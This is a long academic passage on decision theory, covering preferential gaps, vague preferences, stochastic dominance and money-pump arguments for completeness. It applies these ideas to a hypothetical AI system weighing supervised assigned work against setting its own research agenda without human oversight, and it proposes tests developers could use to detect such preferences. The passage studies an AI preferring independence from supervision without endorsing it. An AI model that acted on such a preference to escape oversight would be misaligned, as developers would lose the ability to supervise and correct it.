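4. The collapsing principle states that if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y.
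5. So the banking job is better, which contradicts step 2.

Broome concluded that there is no such zone, and that it is merely vague which of the jobs in the middle are better.

The collapsing principle has faced several counterexamples. Erik Carlson, in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004), calls it dubious. In one of his cases, Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect except that Alf has slightly more rhetorical skill. If it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher, then Beth is definitely not better than Alf, but it is indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth. Broome replied that the example assumes the kind of indeterminacy his principle rules out.

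Elson's own counterexample avoids this reply. He prefers to holiday in large countries, but he doesn't care about differences in size among large countries or among small ones. Ireland is not large, China is, and France is a borderline case. If the three are otherwise equally good, Ireland is definitely not better than France, but France might be better than Ireland. By the collapsing principle, France is better, so it must be large. The same reasoning applied to France and China implies that China is better, so France can't be large. The principle therefore produces a contradiction from an ordinary borderline case.

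Broome accepts Elson's counterexample in his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), though he considers it contrived. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) defend a weaker principle, which concludes only that X is at least as good as Y. Elson's example does not refute this version, which still rules out a zone with vague boundaries. But Broome sees no independent reason to accept it, and *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* concludes that the debate will probably stay deadlocked without a better argument for the principle. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, offers a model that allows both vagueness and incommensurability, while Elson (2017), in *Incommensurability as vagueness*, defends Broome's conclusion without using the principle.

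Even if the principle were true, it would not rule out every gap in an AI system's preferences, because the argument also depends on the gap having blurred edges. A programmer can write a rule that gives a gap exact edges, as in the system described earlier, which scored options on usefulness and learning and required the two scores to agree. The argument is stronger against gaps in a trained network, where nobody wrote such a rule and observers infer preferences from many behaviours that are not perfectly consistent.

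Broome's second argument concerns gradation. Suppose each sharpening of the system's preference gives usefulness a weight between 0.4 and 0.9 and gives learning the remaining weight. With the earlier scores, the system prefers A+ to B at usefulness weights above 0.5, but prefers A to B only above 0.625. So A+ beats B on every sharpening on which A does, and on some others too. In this sense, A+ comes closer than A to being preferred to B. If there is a gap instead, neither A+ nor A is ranked against B. Broome admits that a believer in gaps could explain gradation in other ways, but says this would take more assumptions.

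In another chapter of the same book, Chang objects that vagueness can't explain hard choices. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can settle the question by stipulating that he is. But stipulating that investment banking is a better career than interior design leaves open which is better. Developers would face a similar problem with a vague preference. They could define "prefers B" as "names B when forced to choose", which might settle whether the system prefers B in that sense, but they still wouldn't know whether it would take B if it could.

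### One set of utility functions, two readings

A set of utility functions can represent either a gap or a vague preference. The set with weights between 0.4 and 0.9 ranks A above B at some weights and below B at others. If the set represents a gap, the system weakly prefers one option to another only when the first ranks at least as high as the second at every weight. If it represents a vague preference, each weight is a sharpening, which is one admissible way of making the preference precise.

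| Statement | If there is a gap | If the preference is vague |
|---|---|---|
| The system weakly prefers A to B | False | Indeterminate |
| The system weakly prefers B to A | False | Indeterminate |
| It weakly prefers at least one of them to the other | False | True |
| It strictly prefers A+ to A | True | True |

The third statement is completeness applied to A and B. It is true on every sharpening, though different sharpenings make it true in different ways. A system with a vague preference therefore satisfies completeness, while a system with a gap violates it.

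According to the well-known money-pump argument for transitivity, agents with intransitive preferences can be led through trades that leave them worse off by their own preferences. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson (2016) argues that this reasoning fails if rationality permits gaps in preferences, but works if rationality permits only indeterminacy and still requires completeness. His example is someone who doesn't want to rank a career as a clarinettist against one in law.

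One reason to distinguish gaps from vague preferences is logical. Suppose an agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but does not weakly prefer X to Z. If its preferences are complete, it must strictly prefer Z to X, creating a cycle that someone could exploit. If its preferences can be incomplete, it may instead have a gap between X and Z and avoid the cycle. If its preference is vague but complete, any way of making it precise on which the agent doesn't weakly prefer X to Z must rank Z above X.

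The two readings also differ on a series of choices. Suppose the system takes B when offered A+ or B, then gives up B for A. It ends up with A when it could have had A+. If it has a gap between B and both versions of the supervised work, neither choice goes against its preferences. If its preference is vague, at least one choice does. At weights above 0.5, it should have taken A+ at the start, and at weights below 0.625, it should have kept B. These ranges cover every weight, so the system definitely made a mistake, although it may be indeterminate which choice was the mistake.

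Broome uses a case like this to argue for vagueness. In his version, a student in occupied France first declines a fairly safe journey to join the Free French in Britain, then accepts a more dangerous one. Broome thinks the student must have gone wrong somewhere, and that vagueness explains this better than a gap does. But he doesn't conclude that declining the first journey makes it wrong to accept the second. If the first choice was close to being a clear mistake, the student may reasonably want to correct it, even though the second journey is more dangerous.

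### Options outside the agent's model

Neither reading of the set applies until the system represents B. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), count an agent as aware of a possibility if it could factor that possibility into its present decision without more evidence or reflection. An agent may be unaware of a possibility because it lacks the necessary concepts, or because a familiar possibility doesn't come to mind. In their opening example, a conservationist is deciding whether to release a moth to control an invasive cactus. She wonders whether the moth will eat the cactus, but doesn't consider that the moth might become a pest itself, or that a targeted chemical might work better.

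By this definition, a language model trained on many stories about autonomous machines could still be unaware of B while working on an assigned project. It has the concepts, but may not be able to consider B in its current decision without further prompting. The same model might be aware of B in one conversation but not in another.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have modelled what happens when an agent discovers a new act or consequence, in a theory they circulated in 2010 and published as *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013). Evidence rules out possibilities in ordinary Bayesian learning, but in their theory the set of possibilities can also grow. They build this set from the acts and consequences the agent knows about, and each possibility, or state, specifies the consequence of every act.

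Suppose a system knows of two acts (finishing its project and asking for help) and two consequences (a useful result and a useless one). There are 2² = 4 states. If it discovers a third act, B, there are 2³ = 8, because each old state splits according to whether B would produce a useful result. If it instead discovers a third consequence, such as lasting independence, there are 3² = 9 states, five of them new. If it discovers both, there are 3³ = 27.

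The theory restricts how the agent's beliefs change:

- **New consequence:** The old states give up probability in proportion to what they had. If the four old states had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the new ones receive 0.2 in total, the old ones fall to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08.
- **New act:** When an old state splits, its parts keep its total probability. A state with probability 0.4 might split into 0.1 and 0.3, or into 0.2 and 0.2.

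The theory also assumes that discovering new acts doesn't change how the agent ranks lotteries over familiar consequences. If B is a new way to reach familiar results, the agent's utilities for those results carry over. In the earlier example, where a successful B was worth 10 more than A and a failed B worth 6 less, the system would still prefer B only if it thought the chance of success was above 0.375. But the theory doesn't determine what probability the system will assign to success. If B also brings an unfamiliar consequence, the old utilities don't determine its value either. Karni and Vierø accordingly claim to predict behaviour after a discovery "at least partially".

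Karni and Vierø assume that the agent satisfies the axioms of expected utility both before and after the discovery, so in their model a new option never produces a gap. The agent has no attitude to B until it becomes aware of B, and then it has a complete ranking that includes B. Other models allow gaps. In work by Asen Kochov that Karni and Vierø describe, an agent uses a set of probability distributions when it knows that its picture of the world may be incomplete. As in Bewley's model, such a set can leave two options unranked. A theorem in Richard Bradley (2017) represents a broad class of agents with incomplete preferences by pairs of probability and desirability functions. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses this theorem in a study of later choices. If those functions gave a newly discovered B very different values, the agent would have a gap as soon as it became aware of B.

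Bradley defends a form of reverse Bayesianism, but Steele and Stefánsson argue that it has counterexamples. In an invented case, a system receives no assignment one morning and considers an outage and a public holiday equally likely. It then realises for the first time that outages can trigger automatic notices, and that it has received none. Thinking of this new possibility makes old evidence relevant, so an outage now seems less likely than a holiday, but reverse Bayesianism would keep the two equally likely.

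An agent can also anticipate discoveries without knowing what they will be. Karni and Vierø (2016) assign a utility to consequences that the agent can't imagine and may not exist. A system could therefore have a general attitude to the unknown before it represents B, which might make it more or less willing to explore. But the same utility would apply to whatever it discovered, so the system would still have no attitude toward B in particular. Steele and Stefánsson also argue that agents can predict that their awareness will grow, but they take an agent's basic values as given. Their theory is mainly about beliefs and doesn't determine how much the agent will value an unfamiliar outcome.

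### When the agent knows the option but not its value

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses agents who are aware of an option but can't know how much they will value it. Someone who has never tasted a durian can read about the fruit without learning what it tastes like. Having a child, or becoming a vampire in Paul's imaginary example, may also change what the person cares about. Paul argues that if the value of such a choice depends on what the experience is like, the person can't assign it a value beforehand, and so can't choose in the usual way, by comparing expected values. She suggests that they might instead ask whether they want to discover what their new life would be like.

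One reply is that people can be uncertain about how much they will value an experience, just as they can be uncertain about other facts. If an option the agent has never tried has an equal chance of being worth 8 or −4, its expected value is 2. Reports from people who have made the same choice can help estimate these chances. A system with no such reports might be unable to settle on any probabilities, and could then have the kind of gap Bewley described.

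Whether Paul's argument applies to B depends on what the system values. If it cares only about research results, it doesn't need to know what independence is like, and it may not have experiences at all. But choosing B could still change the system's values if it kept learning while working unsupervised. Suppose it ranks A above B by its present values and would rank B above A by its later ones. Its preferences could be complete and precise at both times. The difficulty would be deciding which values should guide the choice.

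### The case for a settled preference

A system might already have a preference about B even if it has never had a chance to act on it. The best reason to think so is that B combines features the system may have met separately. It might have chosen its own topics under supervision and completed assigned tasks without supervision. If it scores A at 0, adds 2 for choosing a topic and subtracts 1 for working without supervision, then B should score 1.

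This prediction assumes that the features contribute independently. But a system might like choosing topics because a supervisor corrects its mistakes, so that removing supervision lowers the score by 4 points when the system also chooses its topics. B would then score −2. The system's attitudes to A, supervised choice and unsupervised assignments would be the same whether or not the features interact this way. More varied experience could help a developer estimate how features interact, but a lasting combination of both freedoms may differ from every case the system has encountered.

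A second reason is that a trained network produces an output for any input of the right form. Given a description of B, it will assign probabilities to possible replies, even if its training data contained nothing similar. A network that scores options will give B a score, which can be compared with the score of any other option. So it seems the network must already contain an answer about B.

A simple model shows how little such an answer can mean. Suppose a network scores each option by adding a × usefulness to c × independence, where training sets the weights a and c. Independence is 1 for B and 0 for every training example. The usual training method changes c in proportion to the independence of each example, so c keeps its random starting value. If c starts at 0.3 in one network and −0.3 in another, the two can agree about every supervised task. But when B and A are equally useful, the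 first ranks B higher and the second ranks A higher. (A common modification that shrinks unused weights would move both values of c toward zero.)

The first network could have a preference even though c has a random origin, just as people may acquire tastes by accident. If the same weight consistently affected the network's answers and actions whenever independence was at stake, it would be reasonable to call it a preference. Large networks are less arbitrary than this model, because descriptions of new options usually share words and features with the training data.

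The harder problem is that a network takes descriptions as inputs, and B can be described in many ways. The network might give "setting your own research agenda" a score of 0.3 and "working without human oversight" a score of −0.3. Each score is determinate, but together they don't reveal a determinate preference about B. If both descriptions are accurate and neither leaves out anything important, it is more natural to call the system's preference about B vague, with each description acting as one sharpening, than to say that it prefers B under the first description and A under the second.

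An output is better evidence of a settled preference if it stays the same under different accurate descriptions, fits the system's choices between gambles that include B, and predicts what the system does to obtain or avoid B. The evidence is stronger still if researchers can predict the output from the system's attitudes to familiar features.

### What each hypothesis predicts at first encounter

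A person can encounter an option for the first time only once, but developers can reset a system and present a description of B to many identical copies that have never seen it. The table compares the results we would expect from such a test under each of the four hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Repeated first encounters | Small improvement to A | Different accurate descriptions of B |
|---|---|---|---|
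| Settled preference | Same choice, apart from slips | Matters only if A and B were close | Little effect |
| Preferential gap | Choices may vary, unless a habit decides them | May leave the gap in place | May change the choice by triggering a different habit |
| Vague preference | Choices may vary | Makes it more nearly true that the system prefers A | May favour different sharpenings |
| B not represented | No attitude to B until a description introduces it | No effect before then | May lead the system to form different attitudes |

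These predictions depend on how preferences produce choices. A gap permits either choice but doesn't determine how often the system will make each one. A vague preference doesn't imply that the system picks a sharpening at random. Even a settled preference can appear unstable if the software samples the system's replies randomly. For the fourth hypothesis, the test can show only what attitude the system forms after reading the description. Researchers would need other evidence that the system hadn't represented B before then, such as repeated failures to consider B when it was relevant.

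Sets of choices provide better evidence than single answers. Suppose each copy must choose between A+ and B, and then between A and B, with no memory of the first choice and the same description of B both times. A copy that follows one sharpening throughout will never choose B over A+ and then A over B. A copy with a gap could make both choices, but so could one that picks a new sharpening for every question. Offering the poor compromise described earlier alongside A and B could distinguish these two, because a copy with a gap might choose the compromise, while one that follows a sharpening on each question, even a new one each time, never would.

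## Choosing between gambles with incomplete preferences

An AI system may never choose directly between A (supervised work on an assigned project) and B (setting its own research agenda unsupervised). It is more likely to choose between plans that could lead to either. A preferential gap between A and B doesn't always produce a gap between those plans, and philosophers disagree about when it should.

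### Hare's two boxes

The standard case comes from Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). In Ryan Doody's version, from *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019), a fair coin decides which of two closed boxes holds a voucher for a ski holiday and which holds one for a beach holiday. You have no preference between the holidays, and adding a small bonus to either would not give you one. Someone then adds a small bonus to one box, regardless of which voucher it holds. The question is whether rationality requires you to take that box. Philosophers call this opaque sweetening, because the bonus sweetens a box whose contents you can't see.

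Now suppose the boxes hold A and B, and the left box comes with some extra computing time. A+ and B+ are A and B with this bonus. The brackets show each option's scores for usefulness to the developer and for how much the system learns, as in the earlier example, with 3 and 9 for B+.

| | Heads | Tails | Average usefulness | Average learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left box | A+ (6, 4) | B+ (3, 9) | 4.5 | 6.5 |
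| Right box | B (2, 8) | A (5, 3) | 3.5 | 5.5 |

The left box averages one point higher on both scores, so a system with this set of utility functions strictly prefers it. But however the coin lands, the system has no preference between the boxes' contents, because on heads A+ is more useful than B but teaches the system less, and on tails B+ teaches it more than A but is less useful.

The left box wins on any utility function u that values the bonus, because

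u(left) − u(right) = ½[u(A+) − u(A)] + ½[u(B+) − u(B)].

How u ranks A against B makes no difference, since each box has the same chance of holding either. Hare cautiously favours the general rule behind this verdict, which he calls prospectism. Under this rule, you should prefer one gamble to another when every complete ranking compatible with your preferences places the first higher. Doody notes that nearly all economists who study incomplete preferences hold views of this kind.

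### The two principles in conflict

Two principles that both seem reasonable give different answers about the boxes.

- **Stochastic Dominance:** An agent must prefer gamble G to gamble H if, for every possible outcome X, G is at least as likely as H to give something at least as preferable as X, and for some outcome it is more likely.
- **Statewise Maximality:** If there is no state of the world in which the agent prefers the outcome of G to the outcome of H, it may rationally lack a preference for G over H.

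Each box has a 1/2 chance of yielding something at least as preferable as A, and a 1/2 chance of yielding something at least as preferable as B. Only the left box can yield something at least as preferable as A+ or B+. Stochastic Dominance therefore requires the system to prefer the left box. Statewise Maximality allows it to take the right box, because the right box can't turn out worse than the left.

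The principles never conflict when preferences are complete. If the agent doesn't prefer G's outcome to H's in a given state, then H's outcome is at least as preferable in that state. If that holds in every state, G can't stochastically dominate H.

### Why either box might be permissible

Hare himself gives an argument that taking the right-hand box is permissible. You know that if you could see inside both boxes, you would have no preference for the left-hand one. It seems reasonable to defer to a better-informed version of yourself who wants the same things.

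Miriam Schoenfield (2014) appeals instead to the purpose of decision theory, which is to help agents get outcomes they prefer. You know that taking the left box won't get you an outcome you prefer to the one in the right box, so your concern for outcomes doesn't support a requirement to take it.

Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield (2014) argue by analogy with the uncontroversial claim that you may choose an option that does at least as well as the others in every state. They think it equally plausible that you may choose one that does no worse than the others in any state. Doody replies that the analogy fails because having a preferential gap between two options is different from being indifferent between them. Options that are equally good in every state are the same in every respect that matters to the choice, while options with a gap between them in every state may differ a great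 deal.

### Why the left box might be required

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that you shouldn't always defer to your informed self. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. Before the toss, you should be indifferent between them, even though you know your informed self won't be. Anyone who relies on deference must therefore explain why you should adopt your informed self's lack of preference but not its lack of indifference.

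They accept that decision theory should serve an agent's preferences over outcomes, but they dispute what this implies. One interpretation counts the states in which the agent prefers one gamble's outcome, weights them by probability and by how much better that outcome is, and treats states with a gap as neutral. This leads to a cycle. Suppose the system has a gap between B and both A and A+, and chooses between three gambles that depend on three equally likely states:

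| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A+ |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 in state 1 and unranked against it in the other two states, so this interpretation favours gamble 1. In the same way, it favours gamble 2 over gamble 3 and gamble 3 over gamble 1. But all three gambles give the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

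Francis and Gustafsson propose looking at the considerations behind the preferences. In the two-box case, the left box is 4 points more useful on heads and 2 points less useful on tails. It provides 4 points less learning on heads and 6 points more on tails. Both considerations favour the left box overall. Treating each state as neutral discards this information, because it records only that neither outcome was preferred.

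Their positive argument starts from a pair of outcomes that the system can easily rank. Let C be a day spent idle, which is worse than A and B in every respect the system cares about. A fair coin that gives A on heads and C on tails seems exactly as good as one that gives C on heads and A on tails. The same goes for B and C. Francis and Gustafsson show that the system must then be indifferent to swapping A and B as well:

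| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | C | B | A |
| Gamble 3 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 4 | B | A | C |

Each row comes from the one above by swapping C with A or B in two equally likely states. Under the sure-thing principle, the system can ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome, so it should be indifferent between neighbouring rows. By transitivity, it should be indifferent between gambles 1 and 4, which differ only in states 1 and 2, where A and B are swapped.

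The system should therefore be indifferent between the right box, which gives B on heads and A on tails, and a swapped box that gives A on heads and B on tails. The left box gives A+ on heads and B+ on tails, so it is better than the swapped box in both states. By transitivity, the left box is also better than the right box.

A defender of Statewise Maximality could object that indifference to swapping A and C already assumes the kind of reasoning in dispute. Francis and Gustafsson answer that rejecting this indifference even for outcomes the agent can easily compare would mean giving up almost all reasoning from probabilities. A defender could instead give up transitivity, but Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (2019) that money pumps are a more serious problem for agents with intransitive preferences than for agents with gaps in their preferences.

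Stochastic Dominance has the stronger case here. It fits many different attitudes to risk, and Ralf Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) defends it for outcomes that can't be compared. But accepting it doesn't commit anyone to all of prospectism. Doody's main objection to prospectism is that it sometimes requires choosing a gamble that can't turn out better than the alternative and might turn out worse.

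Adding a third state to the two-box case produces an example. The three states are equally likely, and the first two pay as heads and tails did. In the third, the left box holds A− (4, 2) and the right box holds A (5, 3). The left box still averages a third of a point more on both scores, so prospectism requires choosing it, although the right box is never worse and is better in the third state. Stochastic Dominance does not rank the boxes, because the right box is more likely to yield something at least as preferable as A. Francis and Gustafsson think Doody's reasons for permitting the right box would also be reasons to prefer it, which would bring back the cycle.

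### From gambles to an argument against gaps

Negative Dominance is a weaker principle than Statewise Maximality. Under Negative Dominance, one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The left box meets this condition because A+ is better than A. But in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Harvey Lederman shows that this principle conflicts with independence if preferences over a rich enough set of options are incomplete.

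The poor compromise from the running example, which scored 3 for usefulness and 4 for learning, shows the conflict. The system has no preference between the compromise and A, or between the compromise and B, yet it prefers a coin toss between A and B to the compromise. This violates Negative Dominance. Lederman develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and drops independence. In *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2024), he asks whether a related puzzle shows that rationality requires complete preferences.

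Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, turn the conflict into an argument that there are no gaps in value. (They later retitled the paper *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*.) They call two lives incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good, so the argument also applies to parity. Let a be an artist's life, b a banker's, and suppose that the two are incomparable. Apart from the assumption that the lotteries they need exist, the argument has four premises:

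- **Negative Dominance**, as above.
- **Personal Good:** If everyone is equally likely to exist under two lotteries, and one gives somebody stochastically better prospects and nobody worse ones, that lottery is better overall.
- **Incomparability Transmission:** If two outcomes differ only in that one person has life a in one and life b in the other, the outcomes are incomparable.
- **Small Improvements:** If one outcome is incomparable with two others, it is possible to make it slightly better or slightly worse for someone while it stays incomparable with both.

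We now compare two lotteries that affect two people. Suppose the artist's life a scores 5 for freedom and 3 for security, a slightly better version, a+, scores 6 and 4, and b scores 2 and 8. The brackets show the totals for both people.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | a for one, b for the other (7, 11) | b for one, a for the other (7, 11) |
| Lottery 2 | a+ for one, a for the other (11, 7) | b for both (4, 16) |

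Under either lottery, the second person has equal chances of a and b. The first person has the same chances under lottery 1, but lottery 2 replaces that person's a with a+. Personal Good therefore implies that lottery 2 is better. But the last two premises imply that neither outcome of lottery 2 is better than either outcome of lottery 1, so Negative Dominance implies that lottery 2 is not better. The same conflict appears in the numbers, since lottery 2 has higher average totals, at 7.5 and 11.5, but neither of its outcomes has totals above 7 and 11 on both scores.

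Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument to comparisons between existing and not existing, and to incomparable outcomes for whole populations. They say that someone who believes in incomparability could reply by rejecting Personal Good. Some egalitarians reject it because it leaves out equality between the lives people actually end up with. One could also object that people gain nothing from how their lives might have gone. But neither objection has much to do with incomparability, so they think it more natural to reject Negative Dominance.

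Francis and Gustafsson give a counterexample to that principle. A job offers a choice between a sure package of $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation and a gamble with equal chances of $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values both money and vacation in proportion to their amount could prefer the sure package to the gamble without preferring it to either of the gamble's possible outcomes. This preference seems reasonable, since the sure package offers more money and more vacation than the gamble does on average.

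Tarsney and colleagues also suggest a weaker principle that could explain the appeal of Negative Dominance. It requires only that, on every admissible completion, some outcome of the better gamble ranks above some outcome of the other. These outcomes may differ between completions. In the running example, at least one of A and B ranks above the poor compromise however usefulness and learning are weighted, so preferring the coin toss satisfies the weaker principle. They find this reply especially natural if incompleteness is vagueness about which complete ranking is correct. They conjecture that the weaker principle is compatible with their other premises when there are finitely many outcomes, but it conflicts with Personal Good in some infinite cases.

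### What a defender of gaps must give up

A defender of gaps cannot accept both Stochastic Dominance and Statewise Maximality or, for preferences over a rich enough set of options, both independence and Negative Dominance. Anyone who describes an agent by a set of utility functions has already given up Statewise Maximality and Negative Dominance. Giving them up seems acceptable, because both principles depend only on which outcomes the agent prefers overall and leave out the separate considerations that produce the gap.

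These arguments are about what is rational or valuable, and a trained system need not conform to either. A developer could find out which rule a system follows without offering it B by running the two-box test on familiar options that the system has a gap between. The system is acting as Stochastic Dominance requires if it reliably takes the sweetened box, but not if it often takes the other one. Even so, it might treat gambles that include B differently.

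### Plans with some chance of B

A system that has no preference for B over any supervised option may still prefer a gamble on B to one of those options. With the scores in the running example, it prefers a lottery between A and B to the poor compromise when the chance of B is between 20% and about 67%. A developer who tested only pairs of sure options would miss this. Better supervised work can reverse the preference. The better compromise scored 4 and 7, so the system prefers it to an even chance of A or B, though not to either one alone.

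These predictions require B to have definite scores, which an unfamiliar option may lack. If the system's set of utility functions included every possible score for B, it would still take the left box as long as it valued the bonus alongside both A and B, because B's own value cancels out. But it would have no preference between two plans that differed even slightly in their chance of leading to B. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Tarsney describes a related problem that he attributes to William MacAskill: if an agent gives any credence to a theory on which its possible payoffs are incomparable, its options will probably have no defined expected value. Stochastic Dominance can rank plans when their chances of B match, as with the boxes, but it can't rank a sure A against a plan that almost always yields A+ and has a tiny chance of yielding B instead.

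Even loose limits on B's value would restore many of these preferences. Suppose each utility function is scaled so that the step from A to A+ is worth one point, and none puts B more than 99 points above or below A. The system prefers a gamble that yields B with a probability below 1% and A+ otherwise to a sure A, so it would accept a small risk of independence in return for slightly more computing time. It also prefers a sure A+ to a gamble with the same chance of B and A otherwise, so it would give up that chance for the same amount of computing time.

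## The money-pump argument for completeness

A system with a preferential gap between A (supervised work on an assigned project) and B (setting its own research agenda unsupervised) may also have a gap between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. In 1997 Ruth Chang suggested a series of trades that seems to exploit this pattern. The system swaps A for B, then B for A−, and ends up with something it likes less than what it started with. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) develops the case into an argument that rationality requires complete preferences.

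### Ending up with A− or missing A+

The system faces two choices and knows about both in advance. Otherwise, someone who knows more about what is coming could exploit it even if nothing is wrong with its preferences. A developer may be unable to take B back, so suppose the choices concern next month's work and nothing takes effect until both have been made.

1. The system keeps A or gives it up.
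2. If it gave up A, it chooses between B and A−.

At step 2 the system has no preference between B and A−, so it might take A−. At step 1, giving up A could lead to B, which the system doesn't consider worse than A, so giving up A seems permissible too. But if it does both, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* describes a variant in which step 2 offers B or A+, a slightly better version of A. The system might keep A at step 1, because it has no preference between A and B and might choose B at step 2. It then loses nothing it already had, but it passes up a sure gain by missing A+, which it prefers to A.

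Both money pumps are non-forcing, meaning that the system's preferences don't compel either result. In the original, the system could keep A or take B, and in the variant it could give up A and take either option. Gustafsson points out that the original is also a poor way to make money, because the exploiter may only trade B for A.

Cyclic preferences can leave an agent worse off. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and would still prefer X to Y if it had to pay a small fee for X. It starts with X and gets up to three offers: to pay the fee and keep X, to swap X for Y, and to swap X for Z. Each offer after the first comes only if the agent declined the one before. It would accept the third offer, since it prefers Z to X. Foreseeing this, it would accept the second, since it prefers Y to Z. At the first offer, it must therefore either pay to keep X or end up with Y, so it pays.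 It could have kept X for free by declining all three offers. This money pump is called forcing because, given the agent's preferences, it had to choose as it did at every step.

### Gustafsson's forcing version

To build a forcing pump for gaps, Gustafsson asks which choice was the mistake when an agent gives up A and ends up with A−. His answer relies on four principles:

- **Unexploitability:** It is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free.
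- **Rational Decomposition:** If a series of choices is irrational, but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
- **Decision-Tree Separability:** Whether an option is rational at some point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there.
- **Future-Choice Independence:** Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.

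Unexploitability and Rational Decomposition imply that one of the two choices was irrational. Separability implies that it wasn't the choice of A− over B, because A was no longer available by then and so was irrelevant, which means the irrational choice must have been giving up A. Future-Choice Independence implies that giving up A was irrational even if the agent goes on to take B.

This yields a precautionary rule that an agent should not give up an option for a later choice between a worse version of it and something the agent doesn't prefer to that worse version. An agent that follows the rule keeps A and so avoids the simple money pump, but the rule makes it exploitable in a longer series of offers.

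The longer series needs two more options, A−− (worse than A−) and B− (slightly worse than B). In the running example, A scored 5 for usefulness and 3 for learning, and B scored 2 and 8. Let A−− score 3 and 1, and B− 1 and 7. The system then has a gap between every version of A and every version of B. It starts with A and receives these offers:

| Offer | If it accepts | If it declines |
|---|---|---|
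| 1 | A− | Offer 2 |
| 2 | A−− | Offer 3 |
| 3 | B | Offer 4 |
| 4 | B− | Keeps A |

We can work backwards from the last offer:

- At offer 4, the system might take B− or keep A, since it prefers neither.
- At offer 3, declining could leave it with B−, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything it prefers to B. Precaution tells it to accept B.
- At offer 2, it therefore chooses between A−− and B, and might take either.
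- At offer 1, declining could leave it with A−−, which is worse than A−, and could not lead to anything it prefers to A−. Precaution tells it to accept A−.

The system ends up with A−, although it could have kept A by declining all four offers. If Gustafsson is right about precaution, rationality requires the system to accept the first offer, so the pump is forcing.

He also has to assume that if a gap remains when one option is made slightly worse, it remains when the other is made slightly worse. He must further assume that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, however unlikely. The series of offers must also be possible, which someone could dispute for outcomes that can't occur in the necessary order.

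He treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, so his version of completeness doesn't require an agent to have already compared every pair. A calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers, but it can compute any sum when needed. Similarly, a system that has never considered B could still have complete preferences, provided it would rank B against A on comparing them.

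Gustafsson doesn't need completeness to show that cyclic preferences are exploitable, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all presuppose it. For example, an agent whose preferences are incomplete and intransitive need not have the cycle that the argument for transitivity exploits. So if the argument for completeness fails, those three arguments don't apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

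### Remembering what was turned down

Elliott Thornley proposes that an agent can avoid these pumps with a policy of never choosing an option that it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. In the simple pump, an agent that gives up A must then take B rather than A−, because it prefers A to A−. In the longer series, it can decline A− and A−−. If it accepts B at offer 3, it has lost nothing by its own preferences. If it declines B, it can't accept B− at offer 4, so it keeps A.

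Thornley proves that the policy will never force the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows the whole decision tree, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

Suppose the agent has turned down X and now chooses between Y and Z. The policy conflicts with the agent's preferences only if the agent prefers Y to Z but the policy rules out Y and allows Z. The policy rules out Y only if the agent prefers X to Y. By transitivity, the agent then also prefers X to Z, so both remaining options are worse than X. But an agent that could foresee this would not have turned down X, so it never faces this choice.

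The proof extends to longer lists of options. If the policy allows Z and the agent prefers Y to Z, the policy must allow Y too. Otherwise X would be better than Y and therefore better than Z, so the policy would forbid Z. So as long as the policy allows something, it allows an option with no better available alternative. The general form of the policy applies at every step of any tree, and Thornley calls it the Caprice Rule. It lets the agent choose arbitrarily where it has a gap, as long as it doesn't choose anything worse than what it has passed up.

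The policy conflicts with Separability because it allows the system to choose A− over B in some situations but not after turning down A, even though the available options are the same. Gustafsson considers a similar objection, in which an agent is certain it will settle the later choice with a tie-breaking rule that favours B. He replies that his argument does not depend on what the agent expects to do. To block it, an objector would have to claim that breaking the tie the other way would be irrational, which Separability rules out.

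This reply matters for what rationality requires, but less for predicting an AI system's behavior, because a system that reliably follows the policy avoids the loss whether or not departing from it would be irrational. To follow the policy, the system needs a record of what it has turned down. A language model that starts each conversation without memory of the last could give up A in one and accept A− in the next.

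Taken literally, the policy also doesn't stop a system from missing A+. A system that keeps A at step 1 complies with the policy, because it hasn't chosen anything worse than an option it had already turned down. To avoid missing A+, it has to look ahead at everything it could obtain.

### Choosing among whole plans

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule under which an agent looks both ahead and back. It starts from the philosopher Richard Bradley's work on agents whose preferences may be intransitive as well as incomplete.

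Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, describes a teacher who knows only a range for each student's ability:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

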